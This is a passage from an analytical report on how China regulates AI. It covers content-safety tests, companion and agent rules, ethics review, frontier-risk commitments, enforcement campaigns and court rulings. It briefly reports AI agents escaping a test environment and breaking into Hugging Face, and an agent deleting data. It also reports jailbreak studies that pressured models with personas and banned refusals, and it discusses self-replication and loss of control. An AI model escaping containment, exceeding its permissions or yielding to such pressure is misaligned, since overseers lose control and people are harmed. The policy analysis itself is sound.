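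A model can evidently pass most of this test without a Chinese regulator examining it, because a cautious American model also declines to promote terrorism or ethnic hatred. If the filing system has a distinctive effect, it should appear in the political questions. Even there the comparison is rough, because some of the weakest models predate the 2024 document and their scores may reflect age as much as nationality.

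Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models requests that were identical except for the setting, which was China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. In a second experiment, the team varied whether a request would help people act together and whether it favoured the government. The potential for collective action affected refusals more, and the models often refused to help organise even peaceful rallies in support of the government.

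That pattern resembles what earlier researchers found about human censors in China, who tolerated a fair amount of criticism but suppressed calls to gather. The models were less discriminating and refused some criticism that could not have mobilised anyone. A provider has a reason to refuse too much, since it is responsible for forbidden output. The 5% limit on unnecessary refusals is meant to discourage this, but it can only do so if the provider's question bank contains mild criticism of the government, which the standard doesn't require.

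Neither study shows that the Interim Measures caused the difference. Liu and colleagues say that a model's origin combines the effects of regulation, training data, design and the developer's choices. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) cites a finding that even Western models avoid topics banned in China when users write in simplified characters, but not in traditional ones. The likely reason is that censors had already removed those topics from the simplified-Chinese web pages on which the models trained. For Chinese developers, the effects of regulation and training data overlap, because the standard requires them to filter their training data.

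*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research which found that the political restrictions in DeepSeek's R1 model persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on its answers. A foreign company that downloads such a model may therefore import the restrictions with it.

There is much less evidence on time to market. According to Bit Wise, the news site 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, and about 45% of them had completed the filing. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have intended to open them to the public. The authorities announce only successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate or an average wait. Bit Wise suggested that some companies might turn to business customers or launch abroad while they waited, which is plausible but a guess. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised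 to streamline the filing of large models and reduce companies' compliance costs. The number of filings has grown quickly since then, but an increase in applications could also explain that.

### Dangerous capabilities

In 2024, TC260 also addressed more extreme risks in the general provisions of TC260-003. It told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on risks including malware and biological and chemical weapons. It set no test, sample size or pass mark for any of these, and the drafters left the passage out of the 2025 standard.

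Zhang and colleagues nevertheless see the standard's numerical thresholds as evidence of "regulators' willingness to impose capability-based AI safety standards". That reading is generous, because the thresholds apply to a model's answers to a list of questions. They show that regulators are willing to set numerical requirements, but a capability test would measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a server or how much it helps a novice to grow a pathogen.

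A recipe for a nerve agent would probably count against a model under one of the 31 risks, such as harm to other people's health. But it would count as only one bad answer in a thousand, the same as an insult to people from Henan. Because the pass mark is a percentage, a model could give the recipe and still pass with 99.9%.

The standard also sets no pass mark for how a model behaves when users deliberately pressure it. When Cui and colleagues gave models a dangerous persona and then forbade them to refuse, the compliance of the Chinese models fell from 97.0% to 90.6% and that of the others from 88.6% to 61.4%. The Chinese average would have narrowly passed the 90% test. But Liu and colleagues found that the strictest models weren't the hardest to bypass, so a provider's high refusal rate on its own 300 questions is a poor guide to how the model will respond to a determined user.

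## How do the rules reach AI companions, agents and loss of control?

The tests for generative AI assess single answers, so a companion app could pass them all and still make a lonely user dependent on it. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, can cause damage, such as deleting the wrong files, without producing any forbidden text. In 2026 Chinese regulators issued documents on both companion apps and agents, but only the companion rules carry fines. For the most severe risks, China relies mainly on emergency plans and developers' promises.

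### Companion apps

On 10 April, the CAC and four other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026), a departmental rule that took effect on 15 July. The measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the public in mainland China ongoing emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support. Customer service bots, question-and-answer tools, work assistants, and educational and research tools fall outside the measures unless they involve such interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), internal and research uses are probably outside too, because they are not offered to the public.

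The word "ongoing" is new in the final text. The CAC's draft of December 2025 covered any emotional interaction and had no list of exclusions, so a general assistant that consoled a user after a bad day might have counted. The final text doesn't specify how often or how long people must talk before the interaction becomes ongoing, and a work assistant that someone confides in every night is hard to classify. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article on regulating these services more precisely, Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise the definitions and find it unclear whom the measures regulate. They propose different duties for direct and indirect providers. The draft defined "provider", but the agencies dropped that definition.

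Several articles deal with dependence. A provider may not cater to users so excessively that it makes them emotionally dependent and damages their real relationships. It also may not run a service with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' minds or inducing addiction. Goals are hard to prove, because a company that maximises time spent in its app can say it only wanted a popular product.

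Other duties are easier to check. When a user shows signs of dependence, the provider must display a prominent reminder that the content comes from an AI. After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must also remind every user to watch the time, whereas the draft called for a reminder to take a break. When a user asks to leave by button, voice or keyword, the provider must let them do so at once, and the companion may not prolong the conversation.

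The final text requires a provider to intervene and promptly contact a user's guardian or emergency contact if the user clearly indicates suicide or self-harm, or is suffering a heavy financial loss. It makes no exception for users whose family is the cause of their distress. The draft went further and required a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly spoke of suicide or self-harm. This was the most literal requirement of human control in either version, and it would have been expensive because a service with millions of users would have needed trained staff at all hours. Under the final text, a provider can apparently let the model continue the conversation as long as the provider offers help and alerts the contact.

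The agencies made the final text stricter about minors than the draft, and more lenient about old people. The draft would have let minors use emotional companions with a guardian's explicit consent. The final text bans virtual relatives, virtual partners and similar intimate relationships for all minors, and requires parental consent before a child under 14 uses any other companion service. Providers must identify minors and switch them to a special mode that lets parents receive safety alerts, see a summary of use, block particular characters and limit spending.

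The draft had banned services that simulate an elderly user's relatives or other people close to them. The agencies removed this ban but still encourage companionship services for the elderly. Providers must guide elderly users towards healthy use, display risk warnings and respond to requests for help. The measures therefore allow a service to simulate an elderly widow's late husband, but ban virtual relatives for minors. Age is a crude measure of vulnerability, and Dong and Wang would also take a user's mental state into account.

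The agencies also relaxed the limits on training. The draft required providers to get separate consent before training models on users' conversations, but the final text requires it only for sensitive personal information in those conversations.

A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial cyberspace office when it launches a companion service or adds a companion function. It must do so again when new technology substantially changes the service, when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when risks to national security or the public interest appear. Since every launch requires an assessment, the user thresholds mainly ensure that apps that become popular are assessed again. The assessment duty doesn't depend on whether an app can influence public opinion, so it applies to small apps too.

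The assessment must cover how the provider recognises and handles crises, how long people use the service and how old they are. A bank of test questions can't supply that information. The measures set no pass mark, so a provider could report very long hours of use without automatically failing.

The final text adds fines of its own, which the draft lacked. Where no statute or administrative regulation covers a violation, regulators can issue a warning or a notice of criticism and order the provider to make corrections and stop registering new users. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can close the service and add a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan (up to around 28,000 US dollars) if the violation endangers life or health and causes harm. Both maximums are the highest the State Council allows for fines that ministries create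 themselves. Closure is the only one of these penalties that seriously threatens a large company.

On the day the measures took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba ended the companion features of their general chatbots, Doubao and Qianwen, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. Tencent had removed the companion from its Yuanbao chatbot two weeks earlier. ByteDance gave Doubao's users three months to move their data to its companion app, Maoxiang (Cat Box). Several other apps reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qianwen and began to check identity documents. The large companies probably wanted to keep the new duties from applying to their general chatbots. Many of their users seem to have switched apps rather than given up AI companions, so the closures aren't evidence that people have become less dependent on them.

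### Agents

The draft companion rules included "preventing abuse and loss of control" among their principles, but the final text did not. Loss of control reappeared in a policy on agents, which the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued as "implementation opinions" on 8 May 2026. The policy defines agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates the document in full.

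Much of the guidelines on AI agents is industrial policy. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the agencies want to promote 19 typical uses, from factory scheduling to help with court files. On safety, the agencies want tools that can detect, block and reverse an agent's improper actions. They also want to guard against data poisoning, tampering and loss of operational control, and to explore a register that would give each agent a digital identity.

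One provision divides decisions into those that only the user may make, those that an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those that an agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know what the agent decides and to make the final decision. For example, an office agent might read e-mail alone, send an offer to a client with permission, and leave the signing of contracts to a person. But the agencies don't specify which decisions belong in each group, so for now developers decide. The right to make the final decision is also of little use once an agent has made an irreversible payment.

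The policy regulates agents according to where people use them:

- For sensitive fields and key industries, the CAC and the responsible ministries are to decide which uses to permit, and to apply filing, testing and product recalls in accordance with existing law and standards.
- For lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work, the policy relies on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

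The agencies don't list the sensitive fields. Geopolitechs reasonably expects them to include finance, healthcare, government approvals, the courts and public security. But the damage an agent can do depends at least as much on its permissions as on where it works. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026, often did ordinary office work. According to Zhang and colleagues, the cyberattack response team CNCERT warned in March that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete e-mails or core production data. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies.

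The policy is a normative document that contains no penalties and does not bind companies directly. A ministry that wanted to make a hospital agent subject to filing or recall would need a basis in another law or rule. Companies that run agents must already follow such laws and rules, including, according to the law firm Reed Smith, those on algorithms, cybersecurity, data protection and liability.

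The policy doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent does harm. It asks platforms and service providers to define each side's rights and responsibilities in their rules and user agreements. The main guidance comes from the Supreme People's Court, which issued opinions on AI disputes in September 2026. Sarah Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, explains that the court holds the people and companies that develop, provide or use AI responsible, depending on their conduct, and does not treat AI itself as a legal actor. The injured party must normally prove fault, so if an agent orders 500 printers instead of five, the buyer may have to show that the developer should have foreseen and prevented the error.

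Geopolitechs describes the general approach as "deploy first, govern along the way", and reports that many Chinese experts think Americans exaggerate the danger of agents escaping control. They say these scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions, whereas people can impose computing quotas, spending limits and a shutdown switch. These precautions are sensible but work only if the agent can't get round them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had first got out of their test environment.

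### Ethics review during development

Han Kun's *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026) treats the documents of spring 2026 as a single programme covering conversation, virtual characters and robots, with ethics review as the common foundation. Unlike the other rules, ethics review applies to research and development, so it can begin before there is a product.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies published the trial measures on AI ethics review in early April 2026. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), they build on general research ethics rules from 2023, which made institutions primarily responsible for reviewing themselves. According to Latham & Watkins' summary, an organisation whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up an ethics committee. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology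 Ethics Management Services* explains that the draft covered both companies and universities and allowed them to outsource the committee. The final rules still let an outside service centre do the work. Reviewers consider human well-being, fairness, and whether the system is controllable and trustworthy, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). They also look at details such as how the developers selected the training data.

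Three kinds of project also need re-examination by outside experts, as the industry newspaper China Electronics News sets out:

- systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models, apps and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health.

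The organisation's own committee, or the service centre, reviews the project first. The organisation then applies for the re-examination. Central state-owned enterprises and organisations that belong directly to a central body apply to the responsible ministry, and all others apply to the local authorities. A panel of experts has 30 days to respond. The committee makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion, and normally reviews the project again at least every six months. If the ethical risks change greatly, the process starts again.

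Most large chatbots would presumably fall into the second group. A brain implant clearly belongs in the first, but it is less obvious whether a companion app "merges" human and machine. An agent that runs a chemical plant would belong in the third. A powerful coding model that a company trains for its own engineers may belong in none of them, even if it is very good at breaking into servers, because neither hacking skill nor general capability is a criterion. Only the company's own committee, or one it has hired, would then review the model.

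Even in the re-examination, the experts mostly review paperwork. They judge whether the first review followed the rules and was reasonable, and the procedure doesn't require them to test the model. The system is still experimental. In May the industry ministry started a pilot in provinces that have national pilot zones for AI, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

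### Plans and promises for severe risks

The National Emergency Response Plan lists AI among possible emergencies, but it is a plan for the authorities and contains no safety test for developers. TC260 added some detail in September 2025 with a practice guide on emergencies in generative AI services. Zhang and colleagues explain that the guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and hidden backdoors. It recommends that providers monitor inputs and outputs automatically in real time.

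The guide, which isn't binding, follows the four phases of China's Emergency Response Law. A provider should prepare for incidents, watch for early signs, act quickly to contain an incident, and afterwards assess how well it responded. This approach suits an incident that a provider can stop by shutting down its service. It would be much less useful if a model had already copied itself to computers that the provider didn't control.

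In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, also signed safety commitments under the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. They pledged to assess models before making them public and to keep testing them throughout their life cycle, including for alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended). A new version in July 2025 added the risk of misuse in "frontier fields" and gained five more signatories.

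Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had gone further at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. They and seventeen other companies from around the world promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds, and to publish their safety frameworks. According to Zhang and colleagues, eight of the twenty signatories, including Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, have not published a framework.

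Few developers publish their test results, either. The same paper cites a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had released results of their risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but not disclosed the results. Companies may therefore be doing more than outsiders can see, but outsiders can't check whether they keep their commitments.

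The most detailed Chinese framework for severe risks comes from a research institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025. They hope developers will adopt it. The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits of acceptable risk, with thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. A model that approaches a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release.

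One biological red line is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful biological agents. To check whether a model is near this line, the framework recommends tests such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, which are sets of biology questions. A high score means that the model knows a lot, but not necessarily that it could help a novice make a pathogen. Zhang and colleagues also recommend "human uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do with the model than with the other tools available to them.

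The laboratory's framework also starts earlier than most official rules. Developers are to predict a model's capabilities before they train it, assess the model before release and monitor it afterwards. But the laboratory can't require anyone to do this.

### Proposals for the filing system

Zhang and colleagues want to make such practices compulsory through the filing system for generative AI. They argue that China, which already requires providers to document their models and assess them before release, could extend both requirements to catastrophic risks.

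First, a provider would add a "frontier safety policy" to the documents it already has to keep. The policy would list several thresholds of dangerous capability above the current model's level and the protective measures the provider would take at each. For instance, the provider would commit in advance to tighter security or a delayed release if a later model came close to giving useful help with a biological weapon. Regulators could prescribe the thresholds or let developers choose their own. Second, the provider would have to test for catastrophic risks, perhaps with the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, as well as for the 31 risks in the present standard.

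These policies would cover preparation and early warning, the first two phases of emergency response. For the other two, the authors suggest that developers restrict access to a dangerous model, report incidents to the authorities, investigate without blaming individuals and rehearse past emergencies. They also want computing providers to watch for models that copy themselves without permission.

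They argue that China has the institutions for dealing with emergencies, but few rules that require developers to prevent an AI emergency. They identify no compulsory test for dangerous capabilities and no duty to plan for them. They also cite research that found Chinese laboratories acknowledge such tests but have not adopted them systematically.

The proposal is practical because it would use an examination that officials already conduct. The authors concede that safety policies work best against risks that people can foresee and measure, and that companies auditing themselves may under-report. They also note that Anthropic, which published the first policy of this kind in 2023, dropped in February 2026 its commitment to pause development if its safety measures proved inadequate. They see this as a reason to put such duties into binding rules.

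The filing system would also miss a developer's strongest model if the developer kept it for its own researchers, because companies file only when they are about to open a service to the public. The authors recommend restricting internal access to critically dangerous models in an emergency, but the authorities wouldn't learn from the filing system that such a model existed. California's law on frontier AI, which the paper treats as a parallel, avoids the problem by placing its duties on large developers rather than on public services. The life-cycle standards that China's planning commission promised in November 2026 might do the same if they are mandatory.

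### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments or help train its successor. That model could evade control before the public had ever used it. Of the rules below that bind companies, only the ethics review measures clearly cover such a model.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | Whom does it address? | Does it cover a model used only inside the developer's company? |
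|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Yes | Providers of services to the public | No |
| Measures on anthropomorphic AI (2026) | Yes | Providers of companion services to the public; app stores | Probably not |
| Opinions on agents (2026) | Not on companies | Mainly government agencies | Its principles extend to research and development, but create no duty |
| Ethics review measures (2026) | Yes, on a trial basis | Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks | Yes, if the project poses such risks |
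| National Emergency Response Plan (2025) | On the authorities | Party and state bodies | An incident could involve one, but the plan sets no test for it |
| Emergency guide for generative AI services (2025) | No | Service providers | Not specifically |
| Chinese companies' safety commitments (2024, updated 2025) | No, voluntary | Signatories | Partly, through the pledge to test throughout the life cycle |
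| Seoul commitments (2024) | No, voluntary | Signatories, including three Chinese companies | Yes, since they extend to development |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (2025) | No | Any developer that adopts it | Yes, from before training |

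## How are the rules enforced, and what do courts add?

Agencies' own AI rules cap fines at 100,000 or 200,000 yuan, so regulators rely mostly on other tools. The mildest is the summons (*yuetan*), a meeting where officials tell a company's managers what is wrong and what they expect. An order to correct the problem usually follows, sometimes with a warning. ByteDance received all three in April 2026 for failing to label AI content effectively.

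Publicity can hurt a company without any formal penalty. In May 2025 the National Cybersecurity Information Center named 35 apps that collected personal data beyond what users had authorised or the service needed. They included two well-known chatbots, Kimi and Zhipu Qingyan, according to the OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). The centre had found the violations in apps on a single app store within a month.

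Removal from app stores is more serious because it cuts a service off from new users. The stores also do some screening before regulators get involved. In 2026 Huawei added a check for filing and labelling to its store, which should now block unfiled chatbots.

Regulators can impose a heavy fine only for a breach of a statute. The Cybersecurity Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan, and the Personal Information Protection Law up to 50 million yuan (around 7 million US dollars) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Many AI violations also breach one of these laws, because a model learns from data and runs on a network. The police can also impose penalties. The June 2026 bulletin from Merits & Tree lists one against someone who used AI to fake a police interview and attract customers. The last level of enforcement is criminal prosecution. Dang (2026) reports in *China’s top court says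 it treats AI cases with care* that prosecutors charged 4,739 people in 2025 in cases related to "data security breaches", but that category is much wider than AI.

### Campaigns and their totals

The CAC combines these tools in campaigns. It picks targets, has local offices pursue them for a few months and publishes the totals. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) describes a four-month campaign that the CAC announced on 30 April 2026. The targets included disinformation, harm to minors and "digital swill", meaning muddled, low-grade AI content. Officials would also check whether large models were registered and had proper safety reviews.

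The CAC reported on the first phase on 6 July in the notice *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), which Xinhua reprinted. The authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, removed over 6 million items of unlawful content and acted against more than 26,000 accounts. They had also taken down over 1,300 AI goods and nine open-source datasets.

| Action | AI products or apps | Items of content | Accounts |
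|---|---|---|---|
| First phase of the 2025 campaign (April to June) | Over 3,500 | Over 960,000 | Nearly 3,700 |
| Action on unlabelled content, February 2026 | No figure | Over 543,000 | 13,421 |
| First phase of the 2026 campaign | Over 14,000 | Over 6 million | Over 26,000 |
| Second phase of the 2026 campaign | 2,400 | Over 5.6 million | 49,000 |

The 2025 figures come from MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025), and the February figures come from TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). The second-phase figures come from a machine-written summary in OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), which is weaker evidence.

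Between the first phase of 2025 and the first phase of 2026, the number of products rose fourfold and the number of items more than sixfold. That could mean more misuse, more inspectors, better detection software or a broader definition of what to count. The CAC didn't publish how many products its offices inspected, so nobody can calculate what share broke the rules. The number of products fell from 14,000 to 2,400 between the two phases of 2026, probably because the CAC changed its focus. The first phase focused on products with missing filings, weak moderation, poisoned data or missing labels. The second focused on what people publish with AI, and the number of accounts nearly doubled.

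The totals also mix very different outcomes. The CAC says it "dealt with" (*chuzhi*) the 14,000 products, which could cover both an order to add a label and a permanent closure. Its notice lists no offenders, fines or articles of law. Six million items in just over two months is around 90,000 a day, so platforms' software must have removed most of them.

At the end of June 2026, China had 988 filed generative AI services and 598 registered applications, fewer than 1,600 in total. The authorities dealt with almost nine times that many AI products in the first phase alone. Some of those products were presumably tiny agents or copies of one another, and only public-opinion services have to file. Even so, many AI products evidently reach the public without the CAC examining them.

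The notice is better evidence of what officials ask companies to change. Zhejiang's office had companies improve their models' understanding of meaning and run frequent regression tests, which repeat old tests after each change to a model. Zhipu built extra checks for conversations in which a user's intention reverses over several turns, and MiniMax blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software. These measures address weaknesses in a test of single questions, but the CAC published no results showing how well they work.

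### A data company and a model that drew soldiers

Individual cases show more about how the law is enforced, although the authorities often withhold details. In September 2025 the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security found that a company selling training data for generative models had handled facial data and other sensitive biometric information without first assessing the effect on people's privacy. Local police imposed an administrative penalty and ordered the company to correct the problem, according to Procuratorate Daily, which gives neither the company's name nor the size of the penalty.

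The duty to make that assessment comes from the Personal Information Protection Law, not from any AI rule. The Interim Measures on generative AI apply to those who offer a service to the public, so they do not cover a firm that only sells data to developers. The older law applies to almost anyone who handles personal information, so it reached a part of the AI industry that the AI rules miss.

A month earlier, in August 2025, procurators (state prosecutors) in Shanghai's Xuhui district had found that a company's model would draw soldiers smoking, tattooed or in revealing clothes if a user asked for it. Procuratorate Daily reports that the pictures seriously damaged the image of the military, but it does not mention any lawsuit, penalty or change to the model. The most likely legal basis is a 2021 statute on the status and rights of military personnel, which allows procurators to sue in the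 public interest when attacks on soldiers' honour seriously affect their work and harm the public.

Commenting on the case in the newspaper, Pan Jingui, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, said a developer can no longer plead that technology is neutral. He argued that developers take a substantial part in producing each picture because they choose the training data, design the model and filter the output. He concluded that the "safe harbour", which protects an internet platform until someone notifies it of unlawful content, is hard to apply to them. But China's highest court had decided to apply it to them five weeks before the newspaper published his remarks in October 2026.

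### The Supreme People's Court's opinions

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its Opinions on AI disputes, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), 24 articles that guide lower-court judges. The court drew on existing laws, above all the Civil Code. *技术不是“免责牌”* (2026), an account of the drafting in the court's own newspaper, People's Court Daily, quotes a member of the court's adjudication committee who called the Opinions a "normative document". The Opinions therefore rank below a formal judicial interpretation, which judges may cite as the basis of a judgment, but lower courts will normally follow them.

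Under Article 3, a person or company is liable only if at fault, unless a statute provides otherwise. To judge fault, a court looks at the setting in which someone used the AI, how autonomous and transparent the system was, and how far the harm could spread. It also considers what developers and providers did to prevent the harm, what was technically possible, and how well the user could foresee and control the result.

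The rule that a victim must prove fault has important exceptions. Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explains in *规则转译* (2026) that AI built into a physical product, such as a self-driving car, falls under product liability, where the victim has to show a defect but not fault. To decide whether a product was defective, courts consider its purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user had. The Personal Information Protection Law still requires fault but presumes it, so a company that misuses personal data must prove that it was careful. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told state television that "without fault, there is no liability" (translated in China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use*, 2026), which is right for most chatbots but too broad for AI as a whole.

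The rules on cloned faces and voices are the clearest part of the Opinions. Anyone who uses AI to make and publish a recognisable digital double of a person without consent infringes that person's rights. The same applies to training a model on someone's voice to produce a recognisable imitation. False statements by the double that lower someone's reputation are a separate wrong. Close relatives can sue over an unauthorised double of a dead person that harms the person's name, likeness or reputation. A company that simulates a widow's late husband may therefore face a suit from his children even if it complies with the companion rules.

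Victims can seek an injunction without waiting for a full trial. For example, a court official explained in China Youth Daily (2026) that a woman who finds her face in AI-made pornography can ask for one if she has evidence that delay would do damage that is hard to repair. The court can then order both the user and the AI provider to act.

The court chose the safe harbour for false or defamatory output. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells users that a lawyer has been convicted of fraud. If she sends the provider preliminary evidence and proof of her identity, the provider must promptly stop the model from repeating the claim or be liable for the damage. If a user had maliciously prompted the model to make the accusation, the user would be liable too. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, told CCTV News that providers can't predict every prompt and that there is too much output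 to check each answer in advance.

This is a reasonable but incomplete answer to Pan's objection. A platform can solve the problem by removing a defamatory post, but a model has no post to delete, and the accusation may return when someone words the question differently. The lawyer also has to discover the accusation first, and it appears only in other people's private conversations. Members of the adjudication committee said courts might hold a provider liable without notice where the infringement was obvious, under the "red flag" rule in Article 1197 of the Civil Code. The Opinions contain no article on this, so judges will have to work out what counts as obvious.

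The scheme is poorly suited to wrong medical advice. The notice rule covers "personality rights", which under the Civil Code include life and health as well as reputation and privacy. But a patient who follows dangerous advice can't notify the provider before the harm occurs. A court would presumably apply the general test of fault and ask how carefully the provider had tested and limited its medical answers.

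Access to evidence could decide many of these cases, because the company holds the training records and logs. In copyright disputes, a claimant need only give preliminary proof that the AI produced the item and that it closely resembles the original. A developer that denies infringement must then provide facts about its training data, the training process and how the model works. More generally, when a party withholds documents or electronic data without good reason, the court may accept the other side's account of their contents, as Beijing News (2026) points out in a commentary.

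The court was more lenient on other points. Developers may generally train models on personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits, unless the person has expressly refused or the training would have a major effect on them. A developer that offers open-source code for free and discloses its functions and safety risks may escape liability altogether. This fits the court's earlier policy. In March 2026, its president, Zhang Jun, told the legislature that judges had respected the "margin for error" in innovation.

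The drafters could not agree on whether AI output can have copyright or whether developers may train on protected works without permission, so they left both questions out. The Han Kun lawyers Ye, Zhao and Lu (2026) think courts may well treat copying works into a training set as infringement. The court plans to build up guidance through reference cases before it settles either question.

### What judges had already decided

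Lower courts had been deciding AI cases for several years, and Zhao notes that the outcomes sometimes differed. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in a picture of a young woman that a man had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. He had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings, and the court found that the picture reflected his own aesthetic choices. It awarded him 500 yuan against a blogger who had used the picture without permission. In a case that Merits & Tree lists for June 2026, the Guangzhou Internet Court refused to treat an AI illustration as a protected work because the claimant couldn't adequately prove how it was made. The two rulings are compatible, and artists who use AI would be wise to keep their drafts.

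In April 2024, the Beijing court also decided China's first case on an AI-generated voice. A company had used a voice actor's audiobook recordings to build a text-to-speech product. She had agreed to the recordings but not to an AI copy of her voice, and the court awarded her 250,000 yuan. The Opinions now apply much the same rule nationwide.

In the first ruling on a chatbot's false answer, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled for the provider. The chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university campus and, when he objected, promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court held that a chatbot can't make a binding promise on its provider's behalf. It also found no fault, because the provider had warned users about errors and used common techniques to reduce them. People's Court Daily mentions a second case, in which an AI invented a criminal charge and the court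 held the provider liable. The outcomes may differ because a false accusation damages a reputation by itself, whereas the user in Hangzhou had to show that the wrong information had caused him harm.

### How a departmental rule enters a judgment

None of the CAC's rules gives a private person a right to compensation, but they still influence who wins lawsuits. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2009 rules on citation, judges base civil decisions on statutes, judicial interpretations and administrative or local regulations. They may use other norms, including departmental rules like the CAC's, only in their reasoning, and only after finding them lawful and valid. Zeng Lin, a lawyer quoted in Procuratorate Daily, applies this to the Interim Measures on generative AI. She thinks courts can use them as evidence of the care a provider owed and of the industry's standards, but not as the direct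 basis for finding copyright infringement.

The Guangzhou Internet Court had reasoned this way in February 2024. A company ran a website where paying users could generate pictures with someone else's model. When a user asked for Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, the site produced images very close to the original. The Chinese licensee sued for 300,000 yuan.

The judges first applied the Copyright Law alone and found that the site had infringed copyright by copying and adapting the character. The company owed damages only if it was at fault, and to decide that, the judges turned to the Interim Measures and the deep synthesis provisions. The site had no proper channel for complaints, didn't warn users against infringing other people's rights and didn't label its pictures prominently as AI-made. The court treated these omissions as a failure to take reasonable care and awarded 10,000 yuan.

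The court also ordered the company to stop ordinary prompts about Ultraman from producing such pictures, for instance by filtering keywords. It refused to order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data, since the company hadn't trained the model.

If the company had followed both sets of rules, it would probably still have had to stop the copying, but it might have owed nothing. A company that breaks a departmental rule with small fines, or none, can thus have to pay in a private suit. A weakness in the reasoning is that labeling these pictures as machine-made wouldn't have made them any less like Ultraman. Of the three omissions, the missing complaints channel is the most closely connected to the licensee's loss.

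### Suits in the public interest

Private suits work badly when a harm is spread thinly over many people. On 6 November 2026 the legislature passed a law on public-interest suits brought by procurators, which Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports among the day's votes. Guangming Daily traces the idea to a Party plenum in 2014. According to Xinhua, trials began in 2015 and the system took full effect in 2017. The new law has 53 articles and applies from 1 January 2027.

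The law lets procurators bring two kinds of suit. In an administrative suit, they take an agency to court for acting unlawfully or failing to act. In a civil suit, they sue the person or company that caused the harm. Anyone can send them a tip. They can question people, inspect premises, commission expert examinations and copy documents, but they can't seize property or detain anyone. They also can't open a civil case if urging the responsible agency to do its job would protect the public well enough. An AI company would therefore often deal first with its regulator, which procurators would be urging to act.

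The NPC Standing Committee did not list AI as a field in Article 3, but several of the fields it listed cover harms that AI can cause.

| Harm | Nearest field in the law | Suit against the company? | Suit against the agency? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A data firm unlawfully handles many people's faces | Personal information | Yes | No |
| A companion app harms minors | Rights of minors and other protected groups | Yes | Yes |
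| A model draws degrading pictures of soldiers | Soldiers' rights and defence interests | Yes | Yes |
| A gang uses cloned voices for telephone fraud | Telecom and online fraud | Yes | Yes |
| A delivery algorithm overworks couriers | Rights of many workers | Possibly, if the platform counts as an employer or similar body | No |
| Someone posts an unlabelled fake video of a flood | None | No | No |
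| An agent causes an accident in a chemical plant | Workplace safety | Yes | Yes |

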